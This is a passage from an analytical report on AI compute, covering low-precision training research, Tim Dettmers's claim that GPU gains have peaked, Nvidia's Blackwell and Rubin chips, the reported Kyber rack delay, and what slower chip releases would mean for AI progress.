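
The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs. But the study may understate how much depends on scale. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found gains of 7 and 20 times, which grew with compute.

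Other estimates can't settle the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated algorithmic progress from benchmark scores instead of training loss and found somewhat faster gains than earlier work. But it assumed that the gains don't depend on scale, which can't be tested with its data.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large runs, and that C = A × T is therefore the wrong model. But they suggest that progress may instead have favoured large runs because developers expected to have more compute every year and looked for algorithms that would use it well. Economists call this directed technical change. If compute had stopped growing, researchers would have had a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

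The effect of a chip slowdown depends on which explanation is right. If good algorithms can only work at large scale, algorithmic progress would slow for as long as compute growth does. If researchers choose which kinds of algorithms to look for, progress might slow at first and then partly recover as they change direction. The history of 2012 to 2023 fits both explanations because compute grew throughout, and Cunningham and colleagues offer their reply as a possibility without testing it. Kimi K2.5 scored close to GPT-5 with about a tenth of the estimated training compute, which fits the idea that developers adapt to a shortage, but distillation could also explain the result.

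### What training compute leaves out

Capability no longer follows training compute as closely as the accounting assumes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, more than three times its speculative estimate for GPT-5.

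GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.5 despite using less compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, released only six months later, scores 2.65. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year. Since compute fell, growth accounting would credit algorithms with more than the entire improvement.

Much of that post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it generates. Generating them is inference, so its speed often depends on memory bandwidth. A chip with faster memory could therefore shorten reinforcement learning considerably without raising the throughput figure in Epoch AI's decomposition.

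The accounting also omits compute used after training. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That gain requires extra compute each time the model runs. It is counted as algorithmic progress, but it depends on chips that can generate long answers cheaply.

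Low precision probably helps inference more than training, since developers can store weights in 4 bits long before they can train in 4 bits. Such gains lower inference prices, but it is hard to separate their effect from that of other causes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. One estimate for open models, adjusted for hardware, is that better algorithms lower prices 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Better chips, changes in pricing and distillation contribute to the rest of the fall.

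Growth in the total compute of the world's data centres can understate gains in inference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Most of developers' research compute doesn't go into final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments the other 90 per cent. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that experiments used more of OpenAI's compute that year than training runs and inference did. The estimates rest on media reports, but Cunningham and colleagues point to similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models.

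Developers use these experiments to find better algorithms, so some of the progress that growth accounting credits to algorithms also came from chips. How much depends on whether more researchers could have made up for fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

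## Whether the gains from lower precision are running out

Growth accounting covers a period when chipmakers could cut number formats from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4. They can halve the bits only twice more, to 2 and then 1, so this source of gains must end. In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that it has nearly ended. Dettmers had developed widely used methods for low-precision models but left that field in 2024, partly because he saw diminishing returns.

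### The argument that chips have peaked

Dettmers's reasoning about hardware has six steps:

1. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing amounts of computation.
2. GPUs used to improve exponentially, so developers' costs rose only about linearly.
3. GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018.
4. Later gains came from features that chipmakers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that fetches data for the tensor cores, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers.
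5. No comparable feature is left. Better designs for whole racks of chips will still help, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.
6. Costs will therefore rise exponentially, and further scaling will become physically infeasible in one or two years.

The physical reason is that shrinking transistors makes arithmetic more efficient much faster than it makes moving data more efficient. Dettmers writes that a company could easily build a chip that does 10 exaFLOPS (10,000 petaFLOPS), but that no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough. He expects some further gains from faster memory and better ways of packaging several dies together.

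Step 2 doesn't fit Epoch AI's figures, in which the number of chips in large training runs grew faster than the speed of each chip. Developers were already buying exponentially more hardware, so if chips stopped improving, each tenfold increase in training compute would take only about a third longer. For scaling to stop within two years, developers would also have to run out of money, electricity or chips, and Dettmers doesn't estimate when they would.

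The claim about 2018 is harder to check, because it depends on prices and on which gains count. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, which would mean an eightfold gain between 2018 and 2025, but some of that may come from the features on Dettmers's list. Comparing chips on ordinary FP32 arithmetic excludes most of those features. The V100 reaches 15.7 teraFLOPS in FP32 and the H100 reaches 67, so FP32 performance per dollar rose between them unless the H100 cost more than 4.3 times as much. Blackwell is only slightly faster than the H100 in FP32. The dates are also slightly off, because Nvidia's data-centre chips got 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, before the supposed peak.

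Some features on the list can also improve repeatedly. The V100 already had high-bandwidth memory, and Rubin's is 21 times as fast. Nvidia has widened its tensor cores more than once. Number formats fit the argument best, because a chipmaker can go from 8 bits to 4 only once.

Dettmers's conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depends on several other assumptions. He defines AGI to include physical work, expects data for training robots to remain too expensive, and thinks today's main neural-network design is close to the physical optimum. Any of these could be wrong even if chips have peaked. He also writes that Moonshot AI and Z.ai reached frontier performance without many resources. If so, better methods can replace a good deal of hardware, and AI could keep improving even if chips stop improving.

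### How many bits a finished model needs

Dettmers relies on his own research for the claim that the gains from lower precision end at 4 bits. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) examines how best to use a fixed amount of memory. A model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits uses as much memory as one with 60 billion at 4 bits, and either could be more accurate.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer took trained models with between 19 million and 176 billion parameters, rounded the weights to between 3 and 8 bits, and ran more than 35,000 tests. For a given total number of bits, accuracy improved steadily as precision fell from 16 bits to 4, because lower precision left room for more parameters, which more than made up for the rounding. At 3 bits the trend reversed, and the largest models in two of the model families scored close to chance. Keeping 16-bit precision for the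 2 per cent of dimensions with the worst outliers made the 3-bit models stable, but they still did worse than 4-bit ones.

At 4 bits, reducing the block size from 1,024 weights to 64 improved accuracy almost as much as a fifth bit would have, but added only 0.24 bits per weight. Floating-point formats also generally did better than integer formats. Dettmers later wrote that Blackwell implements all of these findings in hardware. Blackwell's formats resemble the paper's recommendation, although that doesn't show that Nvidia got the idea from it.

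The study is weaker evidence for a limit on future chips. All its models used 16-bit inputs, so it measured savings in memory and not the accuracy of 4-bit arithmetic. It also rounded models that had been trained at higher precision, and training a model with coarser weights can reduce the accuracy it loses from them. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer suggested that methods that use sample data to choose the rounding might work below 4 bits.

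A later result suggests that the best number of bits depends on how long a model has trained. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner et al., 2024) found that rounding a finished model does more damage the more tokens per parameter it was trained on. In some of the small models it tested, extra training eventually made the rounded model worse. The paper suggests that a model packs more information into its weights as it trains, so rounding destroys more. Developers now train small models well past the ratio of tokens to parameters that makes the best use of training compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, roughly 100 times that ratio. This gives developers a reason to introduce 4-bit weights during training, as OpenAI and DeepSeek did, instead of rounding the finished model.

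### A formula for training precision

Kumar and colleagues also studied models that train at low precision. They trained 465 small language models at between 3 and 16 bits and found that lower precision acted much like a cut in the number of parameters. If N is the actual number and P the number of bits, the effective number is approximately

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The expression is cubed because the weights, the activations and the stored attention values are all rounded, and rounding each one multiplies the effective size by a similar factor. The loss is then L = A / N_eff^α + B / D^β + E, where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

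Lower precision also reduces the compute needed for each parameter. Kumar and colleagues assume that compute is proportional to N × D × P, so halving the bits allows a model twice as large with the same compute and data. The table starts with a 1-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and keeps compute and data fixed. It uses γ = 4, an illustrative value that roughly reproduces the study's main results.

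| Precision | Parameters at the same cost | Effective share | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 billion | 95% | 0.95 billion |
| 8 bits | 2 billion | 65% | 1.29 billion |
| 4 bits | 4 billion | 25% | 1.01 billion |
| 2 bits | 8 billion | 6% | 0.49 billion |

Going from 16 bits to 8 is a clear gain, but going on to 4 loses most of it. Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits. They warned that the move to lower precision might have to stop before going below 4 bits, because models below that would have to be more than four times as large to compensate.

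That warning came from small experiments. Most of the models had 220 million parameters or fewer, and the largest had 1.7 billion. The researchers rounded numbers only in the forward pass and fitted the formula to integer formats. When they tested floating-point formats, the predictions held well until 4 bits, where integer and floating-point results diverged. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula's predictions differed significantly from measured results at low precision. Its analysis includes the block size and the split between exponent and significand bits. Smaller blocks, which Blackwell supports, make low precision less harmful.

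### Whether 4-bit training can be the best choice

Six months after Kumar's paper, researchers with better 4-bit methods reached a more favourable answer. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, ran all the matrix multiplications of the linear layers in MXFP4, in both the forward and backward passes. Their formula separates the two kinds of damage:

L = (A / (N × eff_N)^α + B / (D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E

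Rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of data. If eff_D is 0.8, for example, the model needs 25 per cent more tokens to make up for its noisier gradients. Here γ is a different constant that adjusts the shape of the curve.

If FP4 runs twice as fast as FP8, a developer can train a model with twice as many parameters on the same data at the same cost. If eff_N is 0.6 (an illustrative value), the larger model has 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times the effective parameters of the FP8 model. FP4 is better if this gain outweighs the loss of effective data, which is more likely when the developer has plenty of data per parameter. Castro and colleagues calculate that models like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which were trained on a lot of data for their size, might have been better if trained in FP4.

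Kumar and colleagues drew almost the opposite conclusion about heavily trained models, finding that they need more bits. But they assumed the developer had fixed the number of parameters in advance, whereas Castro and colleagues let the developer use the savings from lower precision to make the model larger. That option is open to a developer who only has to keep the cost of running the model below a limit, but not to one who has to release a model with 8 billion parameters.

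The experiments behind *Quartet* were also small. Castro and colleagues fitted their formula to models with 30 to 200 million parameters and trained models of up to about 7 billion mainly to check that training stayed stable. They measured almost twofold speed-ups over FP8, but for single layers on an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU. Complete training steps gain less, and in the trillion-token runs with NVFP4 the higher loss could cancel most of the speed-up over BF16. So the optimal precision has probably fallen below the 7 or 8 bits estimated in 2024, but nobody has shown that it has reached 4 bits for large models.

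### Formats below 4 bits

*QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with even fewer bits, down to one bit each for weights and activations. But 4 bits gave the best trade-off, slightly ahead of 3 bits and consistently ahead of formats with more bits. This is close to the optimum that Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found in a different kind of experiment.

Research below 4 bits continued in 2026, some of it focused on the weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) studies k-means quantization, which groups similar weights and stores one representative value for each group, so the values don't have to be evenly spaced. The paper fits a formula much like Kumar's, in which the effective number of parameters depends on the average bits per weight.

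That average includes the scale factors, which take up a larger share of memory as the numbers get shorter. NVFP4's scales add about half a bit per weight. With the same scales, 2-bit weights would take 2.5 bits and 1-bit weights 1.5. Going from 4 bits to 1 would then reduce memory use threefold instead of fourfold, and the model would probably need more parameters to stay as accurate.

A developer could get that saving on an older chip, as with 4-bit weights on an H100, but it wouldn't speed up training. Faster training below 4 bits would need new circuits, which Rubin doesn't have. Rubin is the first full Nvidia generation since Volta to add no shorter floating-point format after its predecessor introduced one, as Dettmers's argument would predict.

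### Fu's reply

Dan Fu of Together AI, who co-invented FlashAttention, published a reply later that December. According to Together AI's summary, he argued that developers use only a fraction of current chips' speed, that 4-bit training could still provide much more, and that existing models reflect old hardware because no model had yet come from clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

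Higher utilisation offers a large but limited gain. Doubling it from Fu's estimate of about 20 per cent to 40 per cent would raise a chip's useful speed as much as two years of hardware improvement at Epoch AI's rate of 1.41-fold a year. Even perfect utilisation would raise it by less than five years of such improvement would.

Dettmers also attributes low utilisation to memory. If memory can't supply numbers fast enough, much of the unused speed was never usable, and better software can recover only the rest. How much Fu's point matters therefore depends on why the circuits are idle. In a training run, where the chip reuses each weight thousands of times, the cause is often delays between chips and badly overlapped work, both of which programmers can reduce. When a chatbot serves one user, the tensor cores are idle because memory can't supply numbers fast enough.

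Dettmers already lists 4-bit numbers as the last of the one-off features. The point about 4-bit training challenges only his timing, because developers hadn't yet benefited from them when he wrote. The point about old hardware also challenges his timing. If models trail chips by a year or two, AI could keep improving for that long after chips stopped improving. None of the three points answers the claim that performance per dollar peaked in 2018, or shows where the next large gain in chips will come from.

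Fu and Dettmers discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast in January 2026. The notes for the episode, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), describe the same division, with Dettmers stressing the overhead of moving data and Fu the unused speed. They agreed on more practical matters, including that AI agents had become useful for serious work. Fu said agents could already help write GPU software, which might help developers raise utilisation.

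### What Blackwell Ultra and Rubin gained

Nvidia's latest chips show what a chipmaker can do once it has stopped moving to number formats with fewer bits. The table compares dense peak rates and memory bandwidth.

| Change | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to Blackwell | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | new format | 2.4 times |
| Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra | none | none | 1.5 times | none |
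| Blackwell to Rubin | 1.6 times | 3.5 times | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |

Blackwell Ultra's gain came entirely from giving more of the chip to FP4, whose rate rose from four times that of BF16 to six times. Some of the space came from cuts to FP64 and 8-bit integers, which Nvidia can't repeat.

Rubin's 3.5-fold gain in peak FP4 speed over the original Blackwell comes partly from general improvement in the chip and partly from favouring shorter formats. If its 1.6-fold gain in BF16 represents the general improvement, favouring shorter formats accounts for the remaining factor of 3.5 / 1.6 = 2.2, or a little over 60 per cent of the gain on a log scale. FP4 now runs at almost nine times the BF16 rate. FP8 improved as much as FP4, so a developer who already trains in FP8 gets the full 3.5-fold increase in peak speed without switching to a riskier format.

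For a developer who stays with BF16, chips have improved more slowly than before. At the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data-centre chips, 16-bit throughput would have grown about 2.5-fold between Blackwell and Rubin, but it grew 1.6-fold. Blackwell kept up with the trend largely by joining two dies, each only 1.26 times as fast as an H100 in BF16. Rubin also has two main compute dies, so its smaller gain did not come from adding another and is in some ways more impressive.

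These design choices can change which precision is best. Kumar and colleagues assumed that halving the bits halves the computing time, which matches the original Blackwell's peak rates. The next table repeats the earlier calculation with each chip's actual rates, again starting from a 1-billion-parameter model in BF16 with γ = 4.

| Chip | Effective parameters with FP8 | Effective parameters with FP4 |
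|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 1.3 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1.3 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Rubin | 2.8 billion | 2.2 billion |

In these estimates, FP4 is the best format only on Blackwell Ultra. The estimates are too optimistic because they count only matrix multiplication at peak speed, though modern block scaling would make FP4 look better. They still show that the best number of bits depends on the chip. Developers can learn from research how much accuracy they would lose with a shorter format, but the speed they gain depends on how the chipmaker designs the hardware.

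### Memory, stacking and larger linked systems

Of Rubin's gains, the increase in memory bandwidth depends least on precision. If reading the weights is the only limit on speed, a chatbot serving one user would run about 2.4 times as fast on Rubin as on Blackwell in any number format.

It also lets the chip use more of its arithmetic. With weights in NVFP4, Blackwell has to process about 350 tokens together before arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. Blackwell Ultra needs about 530, because Nvidia raised its FP4 speed and left the bandwidth unchanged. Rubin needs about 510, even though its FP4 speed is 2.3 times Blackwell Ultra's. Dettmers is right that extra arithmetic is useless without the memory to supply it, but from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, memory bandwidth grew about as much as FP4 speed.

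Stacking dies could also make moving data more efficient, because a signal then travels up through a thin die instead of across the chip. Nvidia's roadmap includes stacking for Feynman, a generation planned after Rubin. How much stacking will help is still unknown, and heat is harder to remove from a stack.

Larger linked systems have already made a big difference. Older Nvidia servers connect eight chips with fast links, while a Blackwell NVL72 rack connects 72. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, puts the memory of an eight-chip server at 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes and that of an NVL72 rack at 14 terabytes, or 20 with Blackwell Ultra. A trillion-parameter model in BF16 takes up 2 terabytes, so it doesn't fit in one of the older servers but leaves most of the rack's memory free for users' conversations.

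Nesov argued that this shortage of linked memory affected which models companies could offer. He thought OpenAI would probably have to keep the relatively small GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough NVL72 racks, in mid to late 2026. If he is right, the new generation mattered because it made large models affordable to serve, a benefit that peak throughput doesn't measure.

The jump from 8 chips to 72 may be another gain that Nvidia can't easily repeat. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia planned to call its first Rubin racks NVL144, but they have a similar design to the Blackwell racks and the same 72 chip packages. The higher number came from a new way of counting, and Nvidia has since gone back to the name NVL72. This fits Dettmers's expectation that rack-level improvements will soon run out, although one generation without growth isn't much evidence.

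### The forecast and the 2026 record

The most direct test so far is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as writing that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips in NVL72 racks. His wording could also mean 100,000 racks, but The Next Web considers that almost certainly wrong because it would require 7.2 million chips.

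Huang has an interest in the claim, since Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and sells it the chips. If his figure is right, it supports Fu's point about old hardware. Blackwell had been shipping in volume since late 2024, so almost two years passed before a model trained on a cluster of this size came out. At 40 per cent utilisation in BF16, 100,000 Blackwell chips could do the arithmetic for training GPT-4.5, the largest OpenAI run in the Epoch AI estimates discussed earlier, in about 24 days. In December 2025, developers were still far from using all the capacity Blackwell offered.

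OpenAI claimed that Astra achieved the best results to date on several difficult benchmarks, so progress in models didn't level off in 2026, as Dettmers had suggested it might. But this doesn't refute his claim about chips, because he counted Blackwell and its 4-bit circuits among past gains and allowed for one or two more years of scaling. It's also unclear how much the better chips contributed to Astra, because OpenAI used a very large number of them. If OpenAI added the 400,000 that Huang says will follow, the cluster would be five times as large without any improvement in the chips.

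Rubin's specifications are harder to reconcile with his claim. He wrote that the world had essentially seen the last generation of significant GPU improvements, but Rubin, the next generation, raised memory bandwidth 2.4-fold and FP8 throughput 3.5-fold without a new number format. However, his claim was about performance per dollar. If a Rubin chip costs 2.4 times as much as a Blackwell chip, a developer who serves chatbots gets no more bandwidth per dollar spent on chips and benefits only from lower running costs. Testing his claim properly would require the prices large buyers have paid for each generation since 2018, which companies rarely publish.

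Rubin's effect on models won't be visible soon either. The first systems arrive in the second half of 2026, and if developers take as long to use them as OpenAI apparently took with Blackwell, the first large models trained on Rubin will come out in 2028. That is after Dettmers's one or two years end, so models released in 2027 will mostly show how much developers can still get out of Blackwell.

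## What a slower release schedule would show about AI progress

If the first large models trained on Rubin come out in 2028, the models released in 2026 and 2027 can't show whether Rubin was early or late. Anyone who wants an earlier sign has to watch the chips and choose which date to track. Each generation is announced, first shipped, delivered to customers in large numbers and, later, used to train a first major model.

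### Four dates for each generation

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 2022 | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| Volume supply | 2023 | late 2024 | August to October 2026 |
| Early large models trained on it | Inflection-2, November 2023; Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | – |

The "release" of Nvidia's Rubin chips could mean any of several dates over nine months. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) dates their introduction to a January event in Las Vegas. Customers got their first samples in February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* (2026). Nvidia shipped the first racks for revenue in August, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports, and Microsoft was apparently the first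 to put them to commercial use. By late October, Nvidia had sold nearly $20 billion worth.

Neither the announcement dates nor the dates of volume supply show a slowdown so far. Nvidia announced Blackwell 24 months after Hopper and Rubin 22 months after Blackwell. Rubin reached volume supply a little under two years after Blackwell did. The date of volume supply is more useful because a company can announce a chip whenever it likes, but developers gain computing capacity only when the chips arrive and have power.

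The lag between a chip reaching volume supply and the release of a major model trained on it has ranged from less than a year to almost two years, and it seems to be longer for bigger clusters. Inflection-2, trained on 5,000 H100s, appeared less than a year after Hopper reached volume. Llama 3.1, which used 16,000, followed in July 2024. GPT-6 Astra, which by Huang's account used more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, came almost two years after Blackwell reached volume. These are only three models, and developers rarely disclose when a training run started.

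New chips help with inference much sooner, because companies can move existing models onto them. Nvidia says the largest cloud companies put Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. It also claims that factory-built data-centre units can cut installation at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days, with the first due in early 2027. If that works, new chips will affect AI services sooner, even if Nvidia doesn't release them more often.

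### A product every year

Nvidia now plans a product every year, alternating a new architecture with a refresh. Blackwell came in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026, and Rubin Ultra and Feynman are planned for 2027 and 2028. Nvidia has roughly doubled how often it releases products, but the time between new architectures is almost unchanged.

Some refreshes also improve chips much more than others, so they can't be counted equally. Blackwell Ultra offered very little to a developer training in BF16. According to Tom's Hardware, the March 2026 roadmap specified four compute dies for Rubin Ultra, twice as many as Rubin, and a terabyte of memory. Without that refresh, the same developer could have half as much computing power per chip package.

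### The dispute over the Kyber rack

The same roadmap paired Rubin Ultra with a new rack called Kyber, which would link 144 chip packages. The current rack, Oberon, links 72.

In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's Kyber rack had been delayed from 2027 to 2028. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* attributed the delay to the midplane, a circuit board that connects the modules inside the rack. SemiAnalysis also said Nvidia had cancelled its fallback, two current racks bolted together, because cloud companies disliked the layout and the work of running it. SemiAnalysis expected a larger system, which links eight racks with optical connections, to be late too or limited to small volumes.

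The board is difficult to make because it has so many layers. The Tom's Hardware article *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs* gives 156 layers for Kyber's design, compared with 15 to 20 for the main board of a high-end server. One defect in an inner layer can ruin the whole board. If each layer had a 0.5 per cent chance of a fatal defect, about 90 per cent of 20-layer boards would work, but only 46 per cent of 156-layer boards. SpaceX is reportedly planning an 84-layer board for its own version of the Rubin rack, and 66 per cent of those would work on the same assumption.

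Nvidia denied the report that Kyber could slip to 2028 and said its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). On 15 July, Huang told reporters in Tokyo that claims of delays to Vera Rubin were "not true" (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). Vera Rubin is the 2026 system that combines Rubin chips with Nvidia's Vera processors. Huang didn't address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

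Vera Rubin shipped in the second half of 2026, as Huang had said it would. SemiAnalysis hadn't claimed otherwise. Huang resigned in November, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. When NVIDIA (2026) published its results on 17 November, she said "our roadmap is on track". Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, writes that Rubin Ultra is still planned for 2027 and Feynman for 2028.

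The highlights in Nvidia's November announcement don't mention the Kyber rack, so the question about it remains open. Rubin Ultra could ship on time in 2027 in the old 72-package rack, and Kyber could follow in 2028. Nvidia would then have kept its chip schedule, and SemiAnalysis would have been right about the rack. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reported that suppliers in Taiwan thought a rack delay was unlikely to change the chip roadmap.

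| Kind of delay | Evidence by late November 2026 | What developers would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Rubin shipped on time, and Nvidia still plans Rubin Ultra for 2027 | speed and memory per chip |
| Rack | SemiAnalysis expects Kyber in 2028, and Nvidia denied a delay | larger groups of linked chips |
| Volume | Rubin sales reached nearly $20 billion in one quarter, but demand exceeds supply | total number of chips |

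A rack delay would probably do the least harm to training, because the chips would still do the same arithmetic. It would mainly hurt companies serving very large models, which benefit from more linked memory. Even so, 72 Rubin Ultra packages with a terabyte each would give an Oberon rack 72 terabytes of memory, 3.5 times as much as a Rubin rack has now. A Kyber rack would have twice that. Without Kyber, nearly all developers could still run their models, although some would serve them less efficiently.

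### Keeping the date by changing the chip

A chipmaker can also meet its schedule by delivering less than it announced. Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin* reports that Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between Rubin chips from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second, apparently because the signals weren't reliable at the intended frequency. Nvidia also cut memory bandwidth. Someone who tracked only release dates would miss both reductions.

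Rubin Ultra may change more. In June, Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* reported that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version because of problems joining the dies. But in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) still described Rubin Ultra as a four-die chip, so its final design is uncertain. Li's *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (2026) reported that Nvidia was testing versions with far less memory because high-bandwidth memory was scarce. If Nvidia ships a two-die Rubin Ultra with less memory in 2027, it will have kept its yearly schedule, but each package will provide much less than Nvidia promised in its roadmap.

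### From a late chip to a less capable model

The case for treating a slower schedule as a sign of slower AI progress has four steps:

1. Longer gaps between releases mean that chips improve more slowly.
2. Developers then have less total computing capacity.
3. With less capacity, they train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer users.
4. Capability therefore grows more slowly.

Rubin's reduced specifications show that the time between releases is a poor measure of how fast chips improve.

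Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and buys another 100,000 over a year. If the new chips are twice as fast, the company ends the year with the computing capacity of 300,000 old chips. If the new generation is late and the company buys old chips instead, it ends with 200,000, which is a third less capacity than it planned but still twice what it had a year before.

The size of the shortfall depends on the number format. Rubin improves on Blackwell 1.6-fold in BF16 and 3.5-fold in FP8, so a year without Rubin would leave the fleet 23 per cent short in BF16 and 56 per cent in FP8.

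With a shortfall of a third, the company would reach its planned capacity about seven months late if it kept doubling its number of old chips every year (log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 years). But AI developers have been increasing training compute by about 4.2 times a year, partly by using more chips per run and training for longer. At that rate, the same shortfall would delay training compute by only 3.4 months (ln 1.5 / ln 4.2 = 0.28 years).

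Capability might fall behind by even less. Effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, has grown about 11-fold a year, so a one-third shortfall in compute would cause a delay of about two months. If the algorithmic gains depend entirely on larger compute, the delay would be closer to 3.4 months. Both estimates assume that training loses the same share of compute as other uses. A developer could protect its largest training run by cutting compute elsewhere, though running fewer experiments might slow later models.

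Much of the loss is temporary if only one generation is late. The table continues the example, with the fleet doubling every year. In the late case, the company buys old chips in the first year and new ones after that.

| End of year | Capacity if new chips are on time | Capacity if they are a year late | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 33% |
| 2 | 700,000 | 600,000 | 14% |
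| 3 | 1,500,000 | 1,400,000 | 7% |

The shortfall shrinks because the old chips bought in the first year become a small part of a fast-growing fleet. If every later generation also came a year late, the company would keep falling behind its original plan.

The company could avoid the shortfall by buying 200,000 old chips in the first year instead of 100,000. If a new chip would have cost twice as much as an old one, the total price is the same as for 100,000 new chips. If it would have cost only 1.5 times as much, the company pays a third more. In both cases it also needs more electricity, buildings and networking, and it has to find the extra chips, which was difficult in 2026.

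### Why a chip might be late

A release delay can mean different things for AI progress, depending on its cause. A manufacturing fault in one part, like the Kyber midplane, leaves demand and most of the supply chain intact. Buyers can use older products or go to a competitor, and the delay ends when engineers fix or redesign the part.

A memory shortage is harder to get around, because older Nvidia chips and rival accelerators also use high-bandwidth memory. A company that can't get Rubin Ultra because memory is short may not be able to get enough of any other chip either. Nvidia is clearly worried about supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. If a memory shortage delayed a release,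 that would be a fairly strong warning about total computing capacity, though a shortage could also limit capacity without delaying any product.

Limited electricity can make a delay in new chips matter more or less. If a data centre has power for only 200,000 chips, its owner can't make up for a late generation by adding more old ones, so efficient new chips become more valuable. But if the site has no power yet, a six-month delay in the chips may make no difference.

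A chipmaker with weak rivals might release new products less often because it can keep selling old ones at high margins, which would slow hardware progress even though faster chips were possible. Nvidia doesn't seem to be in that position. Hardwareluxx lists AMD's MI455X with 432 gigabytes of memory and 23.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with 288 gigabytes and 19.2 terabytes per second for Nvidia's Rubin. Google also sells systems based on its own chips, and SemiAnalysis thinks the Kyber delay could help both companies. If customers switch to them, a late Nvidia product is weak evidence about the industry's capacity.

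A slower release schedule would be the strongest sign of slowing AI progress if falling demand caused it. If AI companies stopped buying chips, Nvidia would have less reason to hurry, and developers would be cutting their training runs at the same time. In 2026, the evidence suggested that demand was strong. Kress described it as "far exceeding supply" on the November earnings call, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. She has an interest in describing demand that way, but the prices she gave are more specific. Observer reports that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, and that rental rates for Blackwell Ultra had risen more than 60 per cent since its introduction.

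High rents for a chip announced in 2022 also show that buyers consider old chips a useful substitute for new ones, as the fleet example assumes. But those rents make the substitute expensive. A company that suddenly needed twice as many old chips would have had to outbid others for them, and if every company tried this at once, most would fail to get enough.

### The release record and the Epoch Capabilities Index

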